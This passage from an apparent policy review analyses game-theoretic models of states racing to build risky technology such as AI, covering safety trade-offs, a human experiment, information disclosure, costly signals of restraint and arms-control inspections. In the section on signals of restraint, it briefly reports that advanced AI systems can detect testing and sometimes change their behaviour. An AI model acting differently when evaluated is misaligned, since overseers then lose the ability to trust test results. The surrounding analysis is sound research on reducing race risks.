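The third change adds a third state to the race. The safest arrangement is then usually one leader and two laggards if enmity or low-tech performance is low, and a three-way tie if both are high. At intermediate levels, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. A third power that catches up with the leader might therefore sometimes make a race between two others safer, though the support for this comes from numerical examples.

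Two limits of the model are harder to remove. Research advances at a fixed rate, so a state that falls behind cannot put more resources into speed, as firms can in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Research also costs nothing, so the model leaves out the possibility that a state might deploy a risky technology to end a race it could no longer afford. Stafford and colleagues think this would be rare, since states can usually invest in some other source of strength. They also find it hard to name a historical case in which research spending alone became unsustainable.

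The other limit is that the size of the gap does not affect how the race ends. A working basic version is as decisive for a laggard as for a leader, provided the leader has not already won. A leader also cannot win by getting so far ahead that its rival gives up. If it could, the paper predicts that corner-cutting would be worst around the point where the laggard is about to drop out, because a little extra progress would matter most there. Laggards would still be dangerous, but at a different distance from the leader.

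### Races among imitators

The states in these models work out their best strategy in advance. In another group of models, racers copy whatever seems to be working for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers who meet in pairs and race to finish a fixed number of rounds. Safe development has a cost and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development avoids that cost and proceeds at a higher speed s, but with probability p the developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. After each race, developers tend to imitate those who earned more.

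If the prize is large and close, a developer's payoff depends almost entirely on finishing first. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they earn it s times as fast and lose it with probability p. The pair therefore does better by being safe if s(1 − p) < 1, which is equivalent to p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than that to spread. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, a safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. If it avoids a setback, an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one, in both cases at s times the rate. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if 1/2 exceeds (1 − p) × 3s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

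When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are a 33% and a 78% risk of disaster. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any intervention. Between 33% and 78%, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, developers would all be better off safe, but imitation spreads unsafe behaviour. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development spreads and is also best, so regulation would do harm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) starts from the same boundaries and also treats regulation as unnecessary outside the dilemma zone.

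That conclusion should not be applied to a race between great powers, because "best" here means best for the average developer. Han and colleagues show that the boundaries stay the same if a setback also harms the other racers, but the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. A one-in-four chance of catastrophe could fall in the zone where speed is "best" in this sense.

They also found that the dilemma zone grows with more than two racers, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who ignores safety and wins. When the prize is remote, steady income matters more than finishing first, and safe strategies usually spread. Developers can then even be more cautious than is in their own interest. The pressure to cut corners therefore depends partly on how close the racers think the finish is.

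### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people play a similar game. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against another participant's. A safe move advanced the company one step, and an unsafe move advanced it one and a half. An unsafe move also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared it.

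Each unsafe move raised a company's risk of losing everything, but the risk applied only if the company won or tied. A player who always played unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, and one who played unsafe half the time faced half of that. The table shows what a player could expect to earn by always making the same move, and how often participants chose the unsafe move from the second round onwards.

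| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe moves made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

If players can choose only between these two plans, the last two treatments are assurance games, in which a player does best by matching the rival's plan. Against a safe rival, safe play yields 59, compared with 49 or 12 for unsafe play. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe play yields 27 or 7, compared with 5 for safe play. But players could also mix their moves. A player who makes one unsafe move at the start and only safe moves afterward gets half a step ahead of a rival who is always safe, and wins with very little risk of a setback.

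Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected more caution at 90% than at 60%. The boundaries in the earlier model point the same way, since 60% lies in the dilemma zone and 90% above it. But the two groups behaved almost identically. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, far too small to distinguish from chance. They then added the 10% treatment, in which participants played unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption in the paper gives this difference the wrong way round.)

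They also expected people who were more willing to take risks to play unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict behaviour in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015. A single choice between gambles is a crude measure of attitude to risk, but the result suggests that people can play unsafe in a race without being unusually reckless.

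The opponent's last move mattered much more. If a player was level in the race, had just played safe and had a 50% chance of playing unsafe next, an unsafe move by the opponent would raise that chance to about 65%. One would expect this behavior in an assurance game, and it also fits the imitation models' assumption that some racers copy their opponents. The models' predictions fit the results less well. Pham and colleagues report that, at its main settings, the evolutionary model built for this experiment predicts unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han get a closer fit only by making imitation nearly random, so that success hardly affects whom a player copies.

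The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. One unsafe move against a safe rival gains a player only half a step, and being half a step behind would raise an even chance of an unsafe move to about 54%. The effect barely reaches statistical significance, and loses it if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. After a round in which both had been unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to make another unsafe move. Across all rounds, position and unsafe play have no clear relationship. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis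 as exploratory.

The true effect of being behind could be larger, because nobody assigned positions at random. Players who play unsafe move faster, so they tend to be in front, and winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Pham and colleagues point out that this mixes the effect of a player's position with the player's habits. Here it would make leaders look reckless and so hide some of the recklessness that comes from being behind. An experiment that gave some players a random head start could separate the effect of position from that of habit.

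Even a clear result would only partly test the idea of the frustrated laggard. In the experiment, a player who stays behind faces no setback. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that when the maximum risk is 90%, a player can do better by deliberately staying half a step behind, collecting the higher earnings from unsafe moves and letting the opponent take the risk that comes with winning. The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* has no such protection, because its gamble can destroy it along with its rival. In the experiment, a player's setback could not harm anyone else, and a player could lose at most a few pounds.

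Language models are poor substitutes for people in such games, although they could play thousands of times with any rules a researcher wants. Pham and colleagues ran the same race with seven models, whose rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people showed all the patterns the researchers identified. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised the models' rates of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In three- to five-player races, one small model, GPT-5-nano, played unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). This pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive more willing to take risks.

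## How knowing a rival's strength changes the danger

The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* always know how far their rival has got, but real governments often have to guess. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better intelligence about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues later showed that the effect depends on how much luck the race involves.

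### The model

Each of two states has a research capability, x, which is fixed for the race. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its technology works without causing a disaster. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is x − s. To each state, its own safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and its rival's safe win 1 − η, where η is enmity. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues, the state with the higher performance always wins, and only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster.

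Each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Complete safety lowers a state's performance by one unit, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is 3, the strongest possible state can be completely safe and still beat the weakest.

Both states choose their safety once, at the same time, under one of three conditions:

- **No information:** neither state knows any capability, including its own.
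- **Private information:** each state knows only its own capability.
- **Public information:** each state knows both capabilities.

A state might not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

### When the better performer always wins

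Suppose capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s to the laggard, so it has no reason to undercut the leader if s is at most Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses Δ/η or 1, whichever is smaller. The earlier windfall clause example uses this rule.

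With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 50%. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to 5% to win, and its expected payoff would be 0.05 whether it won that way or lost. If the gap is only 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 10% and the risk of disaster is 90%. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader can be completely safe.

When information is private, a state can respond only to its own capability, x. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it loses εx/μ, because x/μ is its chance of winning, but it also overtakes some slightly stronger rivals. Stronger states use part of their advantage to be safer, so a difference of 1 in capability becomes a difference of only η/(1 + η) in performance, where η is enmity. The cut therefore raises the state's chance of winning by ε(1 + η)/(ημ), and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth sη, where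 s is the state's safety. The gain and loss balance when s = x/(1 + η). With enmity at 0.9, a state with capability 0.19 chooses a safety of 10%, and one with capability 1.9 or more chooses complete safety.

With no information, both states choose the same level of safety, and each expects to win half the time. A state that cuts its safety by ε loses ε/2 in expected payoff from the added risk, but its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each unit of that chance is again worth sη. Each state therefore chooses a safety level of μ/(2η), or 1 if that is smaller.

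The public disaster risk, averaged over all possible capabilities, is η/μ − η²/(3μ²) when μ is at least η. The private risk is (1 + η)²/(3μ²) when μ is at least 1 + η, and 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) below that. For an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

| Average disaster risk | μ = 1.44 | μ = 3 | μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Private information | 49.5% | 13% | 3% |
| Public information | 49.5% | 27% | 14% |

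When capabilities are public, a race is dangerous if the two states are close in capability. With μ at 3, the gap is below 0.9 in 51% of races, and the average risk in those races is 53%. When capabilities are private, a race is dangerous if the winner is weak, which requires both states to be weak. Both have a capability below 1.9 in 40% of races, where the average risk is a third. If μ doubles, the states are about half as likely to be close but only a quarter as likely to both be weak, so the risk falls faster when capabilities are private.

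Public information can still be safer when enmity is low and capabilities vary little. With enmity at 0.3 and μ at 1.5, the risk is 19% with public information and 25% with private information, because even a modest gap is then enough for the leader to be completely safe.

(Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition for when public information is more dangerous, μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η), which seems to contain a misprint. The two formulas above give a square where the paper has a cube. With enmity at 0.9, the printed condition puts the threshold at 2.84, but at μ = 2 the public risk is already 38% and the private risk 30%. The corrected condition applies only when μ is at least 1 + η. At this enmity the ranking actually changes at a μ of about 1.44.)

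Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race is never safer when each state knows only its own strength than when no state knows anyone's strength, even if luck affects the outcome. A state that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, since it would rarely win anyway. Strong states don't make up for this by being more careful. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, even the strongest possible state chooses a safety of 76%, compared with 80% for a state with no information. Its rivals perform almost as well as it does, so a small cut in safety protects it against many of them. The result has little practical use because a government can't forget what it knows about its own strength.

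Information also affects whether adding racers raises or lowers the risk, a question on which the models of competing firms disagreed. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two racers to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% when racers' strengths are public, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. When strengths are private, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five racers is less likely to be weak.

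### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule that the better performer always wins with a logistic contest function, which turns a lead in performance into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)).

The model represents decisiveness with the number m. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 98% chance when m is 20. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology.

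One proposed example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing work on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the United States had also entered the war by then, and scientists who stop publishing have become more secretive but not necessarily less safe.

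The table below shows how luck changes a race with public information. It comes from solving the model with enmity at 0.9, first for a fully decisive race and then for m = 5.

| Gap in capability | Disaster risk, fully decisive | Leader's safety, m = 5 | Laggard's safety, m = 5 | Leader's chance of winning, m = 5 | Disaster risk, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
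| 0.09 | 90% | 48% | 42% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 66% | 36% | 68% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 99% | 35% | 79% | 15% |

Luck reduces the danger most when the states are evenly matched. In a fully decisive race, each can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so they undercut each other until no safety is left. When luck matters, cutting safety by ε raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning by only mε/4. At safety s, that gain is worth mεsη/4 to the state, while the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The state therefore stops cutting when s reaches 2/(mη), or keeps safety at 1 if 2/(mη) is greater than 1. Luck makes a wide gap more dangerous, because the careless laggard now wins about a fifth of the time, but this adds less risk than luck removes from close races.

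As decisiveness (m) falls, risk drops more slowly with private information than with public information. When information is private, no state knows that it is in a close race, so the extreme undercutting that luck would reduce doesn't occur. Weak states still take risks, and luck lets them beat stronger, more careful rivals more often. Private information can therefore become the riskier condition. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' chart for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens when m falls below about 6. As m approaches 0, states choose complete safety in both cases.

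The value of 6 comes from settings at which the public and private risks are almost equal in a fully decisive race, as the first table shows, so it is not a general threshold. Nobody knows how to measure m for a real technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it from how quickly and confidently participants expect research to advance, but a confident government may be wrong.

The direction of the effect is better supported. With no information or private information, the proofs show that greater decisiveness (m) always raises the disaster risk unless that risk is zero. With public information, they show only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. In simulations, the risk with public information rises sharply with decisiveness, then declines slightly once m exceeds about 20.

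Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that public knowledge can stop weak laggards from cutting corners on safety, but their model only partly supports this. In the table, a wider gap makes the leader much safer, but the laggard's safety falls from 44% to 35%. In a fully decisive race, a laggard that knows it is hopelessly behind chooses a safety of 1 − η, where η is enmity. That is 70% when enmity is 0.3 but only 10% when it is 0.9. A large known gap therefore makes a laggard more careful if it can tolerate losing, but when enmity is high, most of the safety benefit comes from the leader. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also gave weak evidence that falling behind can make players less careful.

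### When the loser's tests also count

So far, a laggard's recklessness has mattered only if the laggard wins, but in a real race the eventual loser may also test dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight rises from zero to a half.

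The effect is easiest to calculate when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. In a fully decisive race with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, each state chooses 80% safety if only the winner's tests count. If both states' tests count equally, each chooses 44%, and the disaster risk rises from 20% to 56%. Half the damage from cutting corners then falls on the rival's victory, which the state values at only 0.1 and so has little reason to protect. In general, the loss a state expects from a small cut in safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η), which here is 0.55.

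This is the deployment externality again, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a public-good effect. When states know their own capabilities, there is also a selection effect: the loser is usually the weaker state, and weaker states tend to be less careful, so giving the loser's choices more weight lowers overall safety. Some very weak states become more careful if they find losing tolerable, because their own tests could spoil that outcome. Moderately strong states then become the most dangerous, and they are more likely to win.

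The weighted average probably understates the danger of separate tests. If both states chose 80% safety, the disaster risk in the model would be 20% however the weight was divided. Two independent tests at that level would carry a 36% risk, as with the two deployments in the first example of a race. The increase from 20% to 56% comes entirely from states being less careful and doesn't include the added risk of running a second test.

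A rival's attitude to disaster matters as well as its strength. If one state is less worried about a disaster than the other, the more cautious state also lowers its safety to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may be less worried about disasters than democracies, though they base this on research into military casualties rather than technology races.

### Publishing estimates of capability

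Two papers offer guidance for a government or independent institute deciding whether to publish estimates of each side's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain and the race is not very decisive. They think secrecy is safer late in a race. Armstrong and colleagues similarly favour openness when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, and secrecy when enmity or the relative importance of capability is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

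Both pieces of advice concern a policy chosen before anyone knows how close the race is. If an institute already knows the gap, publishing a large one will usually make a decisive race safer, and publishing a small one will make it more dangerous. But if the institute published only large gaps, rivals who understood this policy would take silence as a sign that the race was close. The institute would do better to decide in advance what it will publish and keep to that whatever it finds.

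Accuracy matters too, because states respond to the gap they believe exists. American overestimates of Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s helped drive a build-up against a lead that did not exist. States will also cut more corners if they are told that success is near and that a small lead will settle the race, even if the claim is false. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that excitement about language models may be an example of such hype. AI has since advanced much faster than the forecasts they relied on, which weakens the example, but their argument does not depend on it.

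Economists who study competition between firms have also found that information can either increase or reduce the pressure to act early. *Preemption Games* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models competitors who make progress in private and choose when to claim a prize. Secrecy makes them less afraid that someone else will claim it first, so they wait longer. When results are likely to leak, firms rush to patent less important inventions. A state that fears being beaten might similarly deploy a less mature technology, although the model does not include a disaster that harms all competitors.

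*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir) finds that news about the standings can lead laggards to put in less effort. That is a problem for the organizer of an innovation contest, but it could be welcome in a dangerous race. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) finds that policies promoting disclosure by every firm may backfire, especially when competition is severe. However, the firms in that paper learn about the value of a project, not about each other's strength, so the result only loosely supports secrecy about capabilities.

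The main limit of the two race models is that each state chooses its level of safety only once. Capabilities are fixed, and neither state can spy, reveal its strength selectively or respond to what the other does. In practice, states choose what to reveal, as the Soviet Union did when it launched Sputnik and South Africa did when it hid its nuclear programme, but the models take this as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that decisiveness may change during a race and that the two sides may disagree about it.

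A longer race also gives states a reason to watch each other's conduct. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If each is sure the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances past a definite point. A developer that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

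Faster detection does not always help rivals hold back. When each developer suspects that the other may never stop, faster detection means each loses less by waiting for proof before stopping. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. Publishing capability estimates could therefore make a single close contest more dangerous while making it easier for rivals to hold back over a longer period.

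## Bluff, secrecy and reassurance between rivals

Governments work hard to control what their rivals know. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme from closed cities that most maps left out. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1953, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat both tests as displays meant to deter. Analysts can use the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to work out which false impressions would benefit the state that creates them.

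In the earlier example of a fully decisive race, with enmity at 0.9 and a known gap of 0.45, the leader chose a safety level of 50% and the laggard's expected payoff was 0.05. If the laggard can make the gap look like 0.9, the leader will think it can still win with complete safety, which slows it down. The laggard can then win with a safety level of just under 55%, raising its expected payoff to about 0.55.

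If the laggard pretends to be strong, the effect is the opposite. Suppose the gap is really 0.9 and the laggard makes it look like 0.45. The leader halves its safety and still wins, but the laggard's payoff falls from 0.10 to 0.05 because the chance of disaster is now about one half.

A leader that understood this would distrust signs of weakness, so even a truly weak laggard would struggle to convince it that the weakness was real. The model also leaves out the usual reasons for boasting, which are to deter an attack or win concessions.

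### Why rivals believe some acts and not others

A rival learns nothing when a state says it will hold back, because a state that hopes to race ahead while its rival waits will say the same. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished such signals, which anyone can fake, from behaviour that observers believe is tied to a state's real capabilities or intentions.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a message costly. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

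Fearon was mainly concerned with threats. Reassuring a rival is harder, because a deceiver may have more to gain from being believed than an honest state does. For example, convincing the rival might be worth 8 to a state that means to hold back and 10 to one that means to race.

| Signal | Cost if it means to hold back | Cost if it means to race | Who would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a pause | 0 | 0 | Both |
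| Waste money conspicuously | 9 | 9 | Only the racer |
| Leave a tenth of its computing capacity idle | 1 | 5 | Both |
| Leave half of its computing capacity idle | 3 | 12 | Only the state that means to hold back |

Wasting money is a poor way for a state to show restraint, because a state that is racing would be more willing to do it. If a state idles half its computers, the signal is credible because a racing state would need them more. Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance has a similar condition, that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. The cut would have seriously set back a government planning to invade Western Europe. *Signaling under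 the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

A signal can work without removing all doubt. In the two-state example from the start, when each state would lose 110 in a disaster, a state does better by waiting if it thinks its rival is more than about 52% likely to wait. Suppose it initially puts that chance at 50%. If every state that means to wait sends a signal and only one racer in five copies it, seeing the signal raises the estimate to 83%, well above the level needed to make waiting the better choice. When each state would lose only 60 in a disaster, deploying is better whatever the rival does, so reassurance can't help.

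### Four historical cases

Nobody needed to bluff to start the race for the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and German secrecy left the Allies to fear the worst. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as something he wrote to Roosevelt, but they cite a Newsweek article from 1947, two years after Roosevelt died.)

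His regret suggests that better information could have prevented the race, but such information did not stop it once it was under way. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The United States had already spent heavily on the project and was still at war with Japan.

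The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bluffed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would accept that it was behind and give way to Soviet demands. (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the remark to October 1957, but the best-known version is from his October 1960 speech at the United Nations.) The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In September 1961 a new US intelligence estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual totals that year at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

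They argue that the United States built up its forces because it believed it was weak but did not know the true gap, and that it might have held back if Khrushchev had proved his claims. That seems doubtful, because the American force grew from 40 missiles to about a thousand by the mid-1960s, and most of that growth came after Washington learned that it was ahead. Some of those missiles were already on order, but the false alarm can't explain the whole build-up. The case also fits the race models only loosely, because much of the contest was over the number of missiles and the evidence concerns spending, not safety. It still shows that a boast can provoke a rival instead of discouraging it.

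Sputnik was much harder to dismiss than a boast, because a state without a powerful rocket could not have faked it. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957 on a version of its new intercontinental missile, and radio amateurs around the world could hear it pass overhead. President Eisenhower, who had not been hurrying the American satellite programme, now gave it priority. The first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December, but the Army put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

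Of the four cases, the space race best fits the claim that rivals hurry when they learn a race is close. But Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the space race as a close contest with public information and the missile race as a wide gap with private information, although the same Soviet rocket was central to both. Americans saw Sputnik as evidence that they were behind in missiles too. The classification seems to depend on how each race turned out, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. A failed satellite launch also mostly endangers the country that attempts it, so deployment posed little risk to other countries.

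South Africa took the opposite approach and hid its nuclear weapons. It completed its first in 1979, had six by 1990 and dismantled them soon afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which secrecy kept a narrow gap from becoming a race. However, no neighbour was close to building a bomb, and the superpowers were far ahead. (They also call the first weapon thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission weapons.)

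The secrecy was also incomplete. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from both superpowers led South Africa to abandon the test. The United States also stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, whose refusal of international inspections had made it suspicious. Other states responded to the discovery by punishing South Africa rather than competing with it, so secrecy probably did more to protect the country from sanctions than to prevent a race.

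### Inspections that reveal too much

A state that is complying with an arms control agreement may still have good reason to refuse inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show an adversary where a state is vulnerable, a problem it calls the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, one state could secretly develop a weapon while another watches it. Ignoring the lower value of future payoffs, the first state keeps an agreement if

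[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer the first state for complying, G is how much better off that state would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward that a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

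With S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, an agreement requires a detection rate of at least 37.5% if the programme has a 20% chance of success, and at least 71% if it has a 30% chance. Suppose that inspections with a detection rate above 60% would expose so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible when the chance of success is 20% but not when it is 30%. Coe and Vaynman show that some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, however tempting it was to cheat.

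Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. But a refusal is evidence of guilt only if an innocent government would have been more willing to let the inspectors in, and Saddam Hussein had strong reasons to keep them out either way. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

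Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off. That is probably too strong, because a US government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

Inspections can expose weakness as well as secrets. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed them partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies could easily see a battleship being built.

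Careful design can ease the trade-off. In talks on eliminating intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at home. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. A sensor at the exit of a missile factory could detect banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

AI makes the problem harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. AI also has valuable civilian uses, which states do not want to restrict. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) discusses this as a general difficulty for arms control. A data centre that trains a medical system could also train a military one, so counting buildings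 would not be enough. Inspectors might have to see what was running inside, and could then learn commercial and military secrets.

### Signals of restraint in AI

Speeches and statements of principle are weak evidence of restraint, because a state planning to race can make them too. Public safety tests are only slightly stronger evidence, because a racer needs to test its systems anyway and can publish only the flattering results. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced systems can often detect testing and sometimes change their behaviour. Tests would be more convincing if outsiders chose them and published every result.

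Giving outside evaluators the power to delay a release would be a stronger signal, since losing time hurts a racer most. But a government could pressure evaluators from its own country, and using foreign ones would again risk exposing secrets.

Idle computing capacity comes closest to the signal in the table. A racer gives up more than a cautious state by leaving computers idle, and a rival may be able to partly verify that they are idle from a data centre's electricity use. This would still prove little if the state had other computers hidden elsewhere or lacked the electricity to run all its machines. The owner could also switch the idle machines back on at any time, so they show restraint only while they stay off.

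Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes installment costs, which build up over time, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can later recover in part by following through. In his experiments, every type he tested could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A state might create a reducible cost by paying for monitoring equipment that is useful only if an agreement lasts. It is uncertain whether governments would respond as the participants did.

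A concession can be ambiguous even when it gives up something valuable. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of US controls on chip exports to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. A government with that aim would sell chips in order to win, so Beijing can't safely assume that the sales show restraint.

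### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race is risky even without a real race, because it may make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. In an assurance game, such talk could be enough to make both states deploy, by convincing each that the other will.

Even when neither is backed by action, a declaration of a race is more credible to a rival than a promise of restraint, because a state that wanted mutual restraint would usually avoid a declaration that could provoke its rival. A leader who publicly promises to win also ties his hands, in Fearon's sense, because accepting a pause would look like breaking the promise. But companies and politicians often talk about a race to influence people at home, and then it reveals less about what their country will do.

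Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Companies have since invoked China to argue against safety rules and for more military spending.

There is much less evidence that such talk has changed what China does. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. These warnings are not fully independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh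 also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work on the same question.

Critics of race talk generally accept that some of the rivalry is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that the language reflects real changes in strategy, including China's ambition to lead the world in AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues for abandoning the race mentality but says a race has long existed in practice. The Hoover Institution (2026) goes further and describes a "barely controlled" AI race between the superpowers. If each government already believes that a rival's victory would be intolerable and that the danger of a disaster is modest, both will hurry whether or not anyone calls it a race.

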